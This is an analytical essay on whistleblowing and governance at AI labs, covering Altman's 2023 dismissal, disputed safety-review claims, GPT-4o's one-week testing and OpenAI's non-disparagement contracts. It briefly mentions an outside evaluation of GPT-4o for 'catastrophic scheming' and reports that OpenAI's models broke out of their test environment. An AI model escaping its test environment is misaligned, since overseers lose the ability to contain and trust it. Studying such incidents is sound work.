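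The last complaint comes closest to describing a danger. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to the *New Yorker*. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need review by the company's Deployment Safety Board, an internal committee. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that when a lawyer asked whether this was true, she answered "No", because Jason Kwon, who ran the department, had told her something different. She also called the discrepancy a "misalignment" between the two men, so it may have been a misunderstanding. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman released the model without a review. Sutskever, whose memo covered the episode, admitted that he did not know whether the committee had reviewed the model.

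Campbell said the model used in India posed no great risk in itself. She objected because OpenAI needed to get used to following its procedures before its models became more powerful. Murati described her own concerns about Altman as "completely management related".

So the directors' reason for dismissing Altman was not that they had discovered a dangerous model. But their reason still concerned safety, because directors who cannot believe what they are told about safety reviews cannot know whether the reviews take place. Schizer testified that a board could not accept a skipped review and a false statement about it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

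The distinction matters for De George's first criterion, which requires serious harm to the public. If Murati had given the screenshots to a newspaper in October 2023, she would have struggled to meet that criterion, because most of them showed an executive treating his colleagues badly. Giving them to directors was much easier to defend, because a chief executive's honesty is the board's business whether or not anyone is in danger.

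### The five days

The four directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. At noon the next day, Sutskever told him on a video call. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening.

The directors explained very little afterwards, while Altman's advisers worked from his house in San Francisco to make the case for his return. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest business partner, offered to hire every employee to work under Altman. That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. Practical obstacles soon ended the talks.

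Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. She may have been right in principle, given the directors' duty to put humanity ahead of the company, but her answer was very unlikely to persuade people whose jobs were at stake.

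More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. They complained about "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

The large number of signatures isn't good evidence that the staff found Altman honest. Many employees had money at stake because OpenAI was about to let them sell some of their shares. Campbell told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. The signers also knew little about the directors' reasons. According to Toner, Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had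 been a significant factor in its decision. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize how much her own choice would influence the outcome.

### The outside review, and the case for each side

The departing directors demanded an investigation of the allegations against Altman as a condition of leaving. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board. In December, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

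WilmerHale found that the old board's announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the directors had acted within their discretion. It found that they acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security. But it also found that they had moved quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat on the board.

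Critics of the old directors can make a strong case from this summary and the insiders' testimony. The directors nearly destroyed a company over allegations they had not checked with the people involved. Sutskever, who helped lead the effort, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati, whose evidence the directors relied on, testified that they had not followed "a process that could be trusted". The month before, Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic and criticising OpenAI, which made the talks with Anthropic look worse. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director.

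Altman denies the central charge. He spoke of misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He told Farrow and Marantz that the criticism stemmed from his tendency to avoid conflict, especially early in his career. A manager who tells each person what they want to hear can easily contradict himself without planning to deceive anyone.

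The directors' defence is that they could not do their job with a chief executive they did not believe. Two senior executives had brought them similar complaints, which matched what the directors had seen themselves. The directors kept the matter secret because they thought Altman would stop them if he found out, and the speed of his return suggests this fear was reasonable. When the review came out, Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024). Even Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

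The review's reliability is open to question because Altman had a say in who commissioned it. During the negotiations he texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to suggest a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, after which "bret handles the investigation". The public has seen only OpenAI's summary. But Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, and the summary contains findings that embarrass both sides. Its criticisms of the process are probably accurate, because they agree with what Sutskever and Murati later said under oath. The summary is much less useful on Altman's honesty, because it does not state whether he lied.

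The trial didn't settle that either. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose, so the directors could have been right about Altman even though Musk lost.

On the evidence now public, the directors had good reason to stop trusting Altman, and they prepared his dismissal badly.

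### Whether later insiders could skip the board

De George's third criterion concerns what the worker has tried, so on a plain reading every insider has to approach the board, regardless of how an earlier complaint turned out. On state secrets, Delmas is more lenient and accepts earlier colleagues' experience as a reason for not trying. An OpenAI employee in 2024 could cite November 2023 as such an experience. The new directors had joined after close conversations with Altman, had declared their confidence in him, and now served with him on the board. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal.

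The argument holds for only some complaints. The directors of 2023 were trying to remove a popular chief executive in secret, and few safety concerns call for that. A researcher who finds that a team has skipped a test wants the directors to ask questions and order the test. They can do so without risking a revolt, and nothing that happened in 2023 suggests they would refuse. The old board asked Sutskever for evidence and took what he sent seriously. It failed later, when it had to act on the evidence.

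A board that cannot overrule the chief executive is arguably a weak last resort, since De George sends workers there to give the company a chance to correct itself. But the case does not prove that Altman would always win. The employees complained about the process in their letter, and Murati complained about it too. A written explanation, interviews with the people named in the memo, and a public statement from Murati might have changed many minds. They might also have changed too few, since Microsoft's offer and the employees' shares would still have influenced employees however well the directors prepared.

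For most later insiders, then, the board remained a channel they should try. Altman's presence on it was an obstacle, but Sutskever had avoided this obstacle by writing only to the outside directors. Aschenbrenner's case is a better reason to hesitate, because he was an ordinary employee and says he received a warning for sending his security memo to directors.

After March 2024, an insider whose complaint was about Altman's own honesty had a stronger excuse for going outside the company, because the new board had considered that subject, with more documents than any employee could gather, and had backed him. One report to an outside director, with any new evidence, should count as exhausting the channel, and the insider would not have to wait months for an answer. If the danger was days away, even requiring that report might be too much.

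### What would make a board usable

The simplest improvement is a direct line from staff to the board. Sutskever could talk to directors because he was one, but most employees had no such access. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline along with the review in March 2024. In August, Senator Warren's office asked the company how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. Those are the right questions, because managers can keep directors as uninformed as before by filtering the reports. But a hotline only gives directors allegations, and in 2023 they already had plenty of those and no good way to check them.

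*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that would help with the checking. Internal auditors work inside the company and examine whether its risk management works. They are independent of senior managers and report to the board, usually through a committee of directors. The paper describes their role using the Three Lines Model, which many listed companies use. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists who support and challenge them. The auditors are the third line, and they tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

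An audit team could have settled the most important safety complaint of 2023 fairly easily by asking Kwon what the legal department had said about the new model, checking whether the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the model, and reporting the answers to the directors. Because auditors routinely ask such questions, the team could have done this without Altman learning that anyone had complained. Schuett also suggests that the team could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, so that the people who receive a report can investigate it.

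Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers may capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. Recognising it is harder in AI than in banking, because nobody has settled what good practice is. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they come from other industries, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Audit would also have done little about the complaint that Altman set executives against one another, because such behaviour is hard to check against a written procedure.

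For a complaint of that kind, directors need independent advice from lawyers or investigators who answer to them and not to the chief executive. If the old board had commissioned something like WilmerHale's review before it voted, it would have had more than one main witness, and Altman would have had a chance to answer. But nobody can interview dozens of people in secret without the chief executive hearing of it. The directors could have put Altman on leave during the inquiry. That might still have set off the same revolt, but it would have been easier to explain to the staff than a sudden dismissal, and easier to reverse.

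If a lab could make only one of these changes, an internal audit team with its own reporting line for staff looks the most useful, because most safety concerns are about whether people followed a procedure. An employee choosing between the board and the press can also find out fairly easily whether such a team exists and whom it reports to. But neither auditors nor lawyers can give directors power over employees who are free to leave together, or over a partner willing to hire them. McCauley concluded that governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly, because it was "very suboptimal" for decisions that affect the public to depend on one chief executive.

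## Whether an outsider could check the claims

Journalists, senators and the public usually can't order managers to hand over records, as directors can, so they have to decide how far to believe an insider. De George's fourth criterion therefore asks for documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer".

Three claims about OpenAI were specific enough to test. Daniel Kokotajlo said in June 2024 that Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 in India without safety approval. In July, unnamed insiders said that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, which launched that May, into one week. In September, William Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of engineers could have stolen the company's best models. By comparison, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, made a claim that anyone with access to the product in question could check.

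### Pictures that anyone could reproduce

Copilot Designer was a Microsoft tool that made images from written prompts, using OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. Jones found that it produced violent and sexual images, sometimes when the user hadn't asked for them. In a letter to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, he described these unrequested images as one of the most concerning risks (Fortune, 2024). His example was the prompt "car accident", which, according to Windows Central, gave him images that included women kneeling in their underwear next to a crash.

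Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* reports that Jones warned Microsoft in December 2023 and that it refused to withdraw the tool. In January he described the problem on LinkedIn, took the post down when Microsoft's legal team asked him to, and wrote to US senators. In March, after three months of asking Microsoft to remove the tool until it had better safeguards, he wrote to Khan and to Microsoft's board, and made the letter to Khan public. Microsoft replied that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to him.

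Outsiders could check Jones's claims by using the image generator themselves. CNBC generated images similar to those he described, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* reports that its own testers got plenty of offensive ones. A sceptic could repeat the experiment without knowing anything about Jones's motives or his standing at Microsoft. This is about as close as software comes to the Pinto's fuel tank, which any engineer could buy and examine.

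Even so, the pictures proved only part of what he alleged. According to WHDH, he also accused Microsoft of marketing the tool as safe, including for children, despite known risks. The evidence of what Microsoft knew was in his December report and whatever Microsoft wrote back, not in the pictures. Quartz reports that he also blamed "systemic issues" in DALL-E 3, but someone who can only type prompts cannot tell whether OpenAI's model or Microsoft's filters failed.

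### The GPT-4 test in India

Kokotajlo made his claim in the *New York Times* on 4 June 2024, the day the open letter appeared. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it his only specific complaint in the article. The claim was second-hand, because it reported what "some employees believed" about a new version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer's writer found the charges thin but thought confidentiality agreements might explain why.

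The Office of Senator Warren later set out the claim more fully, saying that in 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved the model. Mira Murati's complaint about Sam Altman also involved this board. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes it as a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, whose procedures the two companies had worked out in 2021.

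Some of this was already public. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered Bing's chatbot months before it alarmed American journalists in February 2023. According to Semafor, Microsoft explained that it had tested a chat feature there on "earlier models". Few readers would have guessed that these could include GPT-4, and neither report showed that an approval was missing.

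Microsoft's October 2023 document made the claim look less likely. It described a review of powerful models before their first release and said the two companies had applied this review to several models, "including GPT-4". That could be true even if the review came after the test in India, but a reader who found the passage in June 2024 would naturally have taken it as a rebuttal of Kokotajlo.

An impartial observer that day had no documents, only one former employee's account of what his colleagues believed and a denial from Microsoft, which ran the test. The observer could reasonably have believed Microsoft, but its denial was wrong. Microsoft reversed it after further questions from the press, and by August Warren's office was referring to the company's "admission". Rosie Campbell described the same test under oath in 2026.

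Microsoft confirmed that it had skipped an approval, but it did not confirm that anyone had been harmed. The later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo involved the same board but concerned a different model and decision, so it does not corroborate the claim.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

The *Washington Post* first reported in July 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, according to three people familiar with the matter. The tests were part of OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, a procedure for finding out whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The *Post* cited no internal documents.

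In the same article, a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations had taken a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week had been enough. He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then rehearsed for a few weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Afterwards, he said, the team told itself, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

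The two sides therefore agreed that the testing took a week, but not that a week was enough. The rehearsals count in OpenAI's favour because a prepared team can do far more in a week than an unprepared one. But the representative also said he had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which studies the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them. This seems the more serious weakness, since advisers who have to hurry are less likely to question a result. Still, the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass.

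OpenAI published the results on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch. It rated three of the four kinds of risk as low and the fourth, persuasion, as borderline medium. A commentary also called *GPT-4o system card* noted that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought the model unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming". The commentary called this outside evaluation better than nothing, but much preferred one before launch. It also found no mention of OpenAI fine-tuning the model (training it further) for the tests, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The low scores do not show whether a week was enough, because hurried testers who had missed something would also have reported low scores.

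Other people have since repeated the claim, sometimes in a stronger form. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports that five senators wrote to Altman ten days after the article, and Senator Grassley cited the article in his own letter. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that Altman had brought the launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). In Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers in another case alleged that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of testing into a week. In support, they quoted an employee's remark about the launch party that the *Post* had printed two years earlier.

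An assessor should not count these as four new sources. The tests in the *Post*'s article also concerned catastrophes, not how a chatbot answers someone in despair, so longer tests might well have missed the harm the families describe. The lawsuits could still produce better evidence than the article did, because a court can order a company to hand over its emails. The Raines expect to show that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever resigned over it (Tech Justice Law Project). Sutskever did not hint in his farewell statement that he was leaving because of the release.

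### What Saunders told the Senate

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. He told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had not prioritized internal security (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He said that for "long periods of time", vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

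He did not say that anyone had stolen anything, and he did not give dates, describe the vulnerabilities, or say whether managers knew about them. An outsider cannot tell whether a thief would have needed one command or several weeks of skilled work, which greatly affects how serious the lapse was. The only attachment to his statement was the open letter from June. A list of who had access to the models, or the dates on which OpenAI found and fixed the flaws, would have settled most of these questions. Some vagueness was sensible, because describing an unfixed flaw would help a thief.

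Saunders's claim still deserves more weight than a rumour, because he put his name to it, he was describing what he himself could have done, and lying to Congress is a crime. He acknowledged that OpenAI had said publicly that it took security seriously, but that statement is too general to rebut his claim. The breach of early 2023 neither confirms nor refutes the claim, since that hacker came from outside and never reached the systems that held the models.

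Saunders also testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its tests for dangerous capabilities. He had left the company before the GPT-4o tests, so he could not confirm the *Post*'s article firsthand. At most, he witnessed earlier cases of the same habit.

### The claims side by side

| Claim | Who made it | Documents shown | Company's answer | What later emerged |
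|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | Kokotajlo, June 2024 | None | Microsoft denied it | Microsoft reversed its denial; Campbell described the test under oath |
| OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week | Three unnamed people, July 2024 | None | OpenAI agreed about the week but said it was enough | OpenAI published low risk scores; whether a week was enough is still disputed |
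| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models | Saunders, September 2024 | None about security | General assurances | No public confirmation |
| Copilot Designer produced harmful images from harmless prompts | Jones, December 2023 to March 2024 | Prompts and images | Microsoft pointed him to internal channels | CNBC and Tom's Hardware produced similar images |

None of the claims about OpenAI came with documents, but the companies confirmed the central fact in two of them within about two months. A lack of documents is therefore weak evidence that an insider's claim is false. It does limit what the insider can expect to achieve, because a company can dismiss the claim until somebody else confirms it.

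De George's criterion concerns the evidence a worker *has*, whereas outsiders see only what the worker shows. Saunders may have known exactly which records would prove his point. Judging by how the *Times* worded his claim, Kokotajlo had less evidence. If neither could produce documents, neither had a duty to speak under De George's criteria, but the 1981 text permitted both to do so. Under Novakovic's stricter reading, which permits speaking only with documents, both were at fault, even though Kokotajlo was right. This is a good reason to prefer the 1981 text here.

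### Why a lab's faults are hard to document

The evidence about a lab is mostly in test results, access logs and messages on the company's own computers, whereas a Ford engineer worried about the Pinto could point to a part in every Pinto on the road. An employee who copies a lab's records may breach a contract, and may break the law if they contain trade secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal shows that even a small disclosure can put an employee's job at risk, since the dispute over his document was about a single line on planning for AGI. The best documented complaint of the period was about the contracts OpenAI gave to departing employees, who had their own copies.

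Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reproduces a statement by Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the open letter. Hilton wrote that the public has no good way to tell whether a company is keeping its voluntary commitments. OpenAI's contracts had once threatened staff with the loss of vested equity if the company dismissed them for cause, which included breaking confidentiality. OpenAI had withdrawn that clause, but Hilton thought employees might still fear being fired and sued for damages. His example of a commitment nobody could check was the Preparedness Framework, whose teams might have "insufficient time" for their work. He wrote this about five weeks before the *Post* reported on GPT-4o.

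Members of Congress have trouble getting such records too. In August 2024, Warren's office asked OpenAI for a detailed account of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, but a senator's letter does not oblige a company to comply. Two years later, after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, Congressman Greg Casar asked for the logs. Casar (2026) complained that the company answered without releasing them.

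Documents are especially hard to find when the complaint is that something did not happen. If a safety board never reviewed a model, there are no minutes to leak. The company, however, can refute a false charge by producing a dated approval. If it offers only a denial, an observer should trust that denial somewhat less. This is modest evidence, since companies have legitimate reasons to keep internal papers private and a spokesperson may not know what happened. Still, it would have helped a reader of the *Times* in June 2024, when Microsoft denied a charge that it later had to admit was true.

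Saunders thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, and no document in OpenAI's files could have shown whether he was right. An insider can document the grounds for a forecast, such as test scores or a budget, or document that executives privately believe it, and either would be informative to the public. But the forecast is still a judgement, and requiring documents to prove it would rule out almost every warning about future systems.

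An insider who cannot take documents can still describe them. If the insider names the model, the month, the committee and the record that would settle the matter, a regulator or reporter knows what to ask for, and the company finds it harder to answer vaguely. The India claim was weak evidence, but it named a company, a product and a missing approval, so Microsoft eventually had to give a definite answer. OpenAI faced no such pressure over Saunders's claim.

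### Whether several witnesses can replace a document

Courts and newspapers often accept a fact because several people attest to it, and De George's reasonable observer could do the same. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they learned the fact separately. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab rushed its tests, and that each witness is three times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. Three independent witnesses multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to about 87%. If all three are repeating what one colleague told them, the odds only triple, and the probability is about 43%.

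Safety researchers at one company seldom form their views fully independently. They talk to one another, and many of them took the job because they already thought AI was dangerous. Critics can fairly reply that a dozen worried researchers may all be making the same mistake. Platformer's writer predicted that readers would find in the open letter whatever they already believed about AI safety.

That objection is strong against opinions but much weaker against observations. Shared beliefs may well lead a group to call a company reckless, but they hardly affect anyone's ability to count the days between the start of testing and the launch. The GPT-4o sources had good grounds for saying that the tests took a week. Their verdict that OpenAI had "failed" deserves less weight because it depends on how much testing they thought such a model needed.

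A signature on the open letter does not show that the signatory had seen a danger. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed it, wrote that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at his present or former employers. He wanted all labs to guarantee the right to speak. Anyone citing the letter's thirteen signatures as evidence about OpenAI would therefore need to find out what each signatory had seen.

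Agreement is most convincing when it comes from someone with a reason to deny the claim. OpenAI's representative defended the GPT-4o tests but confirmed that they took a week, which is stronger evidence than the same account from a fourth unhappy colleague. Microsoft withdrew its denial about India, though it had every reason to stand by it. Saunders's claim has no such support. Aschenbrenner also thought OpenAI's security was poor, but he was mainly worried about foreign spies, and he belonged to the Superalignment team, whose work Saunders described to the Senate using "we". Confirmation from a member of OpenAI's security staff who thought that team worried too much would be far more convincing.

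## Agreements that kept leavers silent, and the complaint to the SEC

In De George's textbook, the duty to speak requires a chance of success that is worth the risk to the employee, so the duty weakens as the employee stands to lose more. An assessor usually has to guess at that loss, but OpenAI stated much of it in its exit papers for people who left before late May 2024.

### How the exit papers worked

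OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity. Once equity has vested, employees normally regard it as theirs, like salary already in the bank. Vox (2024) reported on 17 May that OpenAI treated it differently, and a second Vox article five days later used hundreds of pages of leaked documents to show how. The process had five parts:

1. OpenAI sent the leaver a letter stating that anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them.
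2. The release contained a promise not to make disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date.
3. The signer also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever".
4. A signer who broke either promise became liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit.
5. In return, the signer got only the equity they had already earned.

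Under the second promise, even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation, according to the original Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees still at OpenAI therefore had little chance of hearing about the terms before they left themselves.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, leavers had seven days to sign the papers instead of the full 60, which is very little time to find a lawyer and decide about what could be millions of dollars. One person asked for another week and was refused. Another asked for two, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

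One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events when a private company's staff can sell their shares. Shares that the owner may never sell are worth little. The change also let OpenAI punish a refusal and still say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity.

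OpenAI's power to do all this came from the incorporation documents of the company that held the staff's equity. They repeated the 60-day rule and allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and to choose who could sell in a tender offer. So even leavers who signed nothing and said nothing critical still depended on OpenAI's goodwill to keep or sell their equity.

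*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that followed the Vox articles, estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement. That is an upper guess, since several people on the original list wrote in to say that they had never signed. The post also read the contract as forbidding anything that might reduce OpenAI's value. Jacob Hilton thought this reading too broad, and the post conceded that he might be right, but the contract banned criticism either way.

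The post's best point is that the silence of former employees can mislead outsiders. If hundreds of them say nothing against a company, an outsider will tend to infer that they have little to say. That inference was unreliable at OpenAI, and the secrecy clause kept outsiders from knowing this. The writers proposed that everyone who was free to criticise OpenAI should publicly state that they were free to do so, which would make the silence of the rest more informative.

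### Two people who refused

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote online that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with about $350,000 at most. He added that they were doing fine and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

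By refusing, he had kept the right to criticise the company, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI still barred him from publishing what he had learned there. This helps to explain why he provided no documents with his claim about the GPT-4 test in India.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed that same month, told Patel that he was just short of his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest. OpenAI offered him the equity anyway if he signed, and he turned down "close to a million dollars".

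Kokotajlo stood to lose pay he had already earned, while OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner something he did not yet own in exchange for his silence. The second is closer to an ordinary severance deal, which Aschenbrenner himself said might be a different matter. Still, he had worked for most of the qualifying period, and OpenAI had chosen the date of his dismissal. The million dollars at stake also gave him a strong reason to keep quiet, even though it was not yet his.

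Neither man had a duty under De George's criteria to refuse to sign. Refusing discloses nothing by itself, so it could prevent harm only if the person later had something important to say and somebody acted on it. That chance was too slim to oblige anyone to give up most of a family's savings. Kokotajlo's choice went well beyond what the criteria require. It is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he could have said, but it doesn't show that his fears were correct.

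### Altman's apology and the release

OpenAI first told Vox that it would not cancel vested equity if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy. Asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day, 18 May, Sam Altman acknowledged on Twitter that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, that he "did not know this was happening", and that he should have known.

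Jason Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay. But Vox found Kwon's own signature on a separation letter that included the 60-day rule in plain words, and Altman's signature on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not directly answer.

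Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents, but he may not have read them. Chief executives sign many documents that lawyers give them, so his account is possible. Kwon's is harder to accept, because the letter contained little legal language and was about the threat itself. Fortune (2025) later covered an attempt by twelve former employees to support Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which Todor Markov declared that Altman had lied to staff about the agreements. The judge rejected the group's brief because it did not help with the legal questions then before the court, so the filing did not settle what Altman knew.

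OpenAI's practical response was better than its explanation. On 22 May it announced it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from the ones they had signed, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. The next day it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. Under those terms, Kokotajlo kept the equity he had been prepared to lose.

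Because of the exception for mutual promises, leavers were still bound if OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. These were probably the more senior leavers, who could negotiate. Vox noted that the company had not yet promised to let critics sell their equity in every tender offer, although a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell and that OpenAI expected this to continue. One person who had left in OpenAI's nonprofit days received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning that agreement, and had to ask human resources for permission to say they were free to criticize the company.

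### Anthropic's own clauses

Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and presents itself as the more cautious company, had used similar clauses. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in 2024 that it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had come to think that even this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms since 1 June.

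That date is about ten days after OpenAI's announcement, so the Vox articles probably prompted the change. McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. A critic who had seen some of the agreements objected that they were perfectly clear and forbade signers to mention the clause at all. In a follow-up, McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had offered such confidential agreements, and repeated that signers could now talk about them.

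Refusing to sign put far more money at risk at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Someone leaving Anthropic could turn down a severance payment and keep everything they had earned, whereas someone leaving OpenAI could not count on that. But the secrecy was the same at both companies and misled outsiders in the same way. Anthropic had paid for part of its former staff's silence before mid-2024, so that silence was not reliable evidence that they were content.

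### The complaint to the SEC

Around the time OpenAI released its former staff from these agreements, or soon after, someone was preparing a complaint about whether its contracts were legal. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) dates the formal filing with the SEC to June 2024. The public learned of it on 13 July, when the newspaper described a seven-page follow-up letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler, obtained from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

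The whistleblowers have not been publicly identified. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes the letter as representing "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, so there may have been only one. Their lawyer, Kohn (2024), described them in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* as employees or former employees. The complaint is also secret. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, its details must stay confidential to protect the investigation.

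The rule at issue, SEC Rule 21F-17(a), forbids companies to impede people from communicating with the SEC about possible breaches of securities law, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. The SEC made the rule under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. OpenAI was not publicly traded, but Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) notes that the regulations also cover privately held companies. Kohn alleged that four features of the agreements broke the law.

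| Alleged term | How it could discourage a report |
|---|---|
| A ban on disparagement with no exception for reports to the SEC | An employee might think that reporting a breach of securities law would itself breach the contract |
| OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | The company would learn of the report first, and who was making it |
| Secrecy about agreements that themselves broke securities rules | An employee could not safely show the contract to anyone |
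| A waiver of whistleblower awards | The employee would lose the money that Congress meant as an incentive and a cushion |

The term requiring the employer's consent seems the worst of the four. The SEC accepts anonymous reports because employers punish people who make them, and an employee who has to ask the employer's permission cannot report anonymously.

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms. This addressed only part of the complaint, because removing those terms does not remove a consent requirement or restore a waived award. If the policy permits what a contract forbids, an employee also may not know which one OpenAI would rely on in court.

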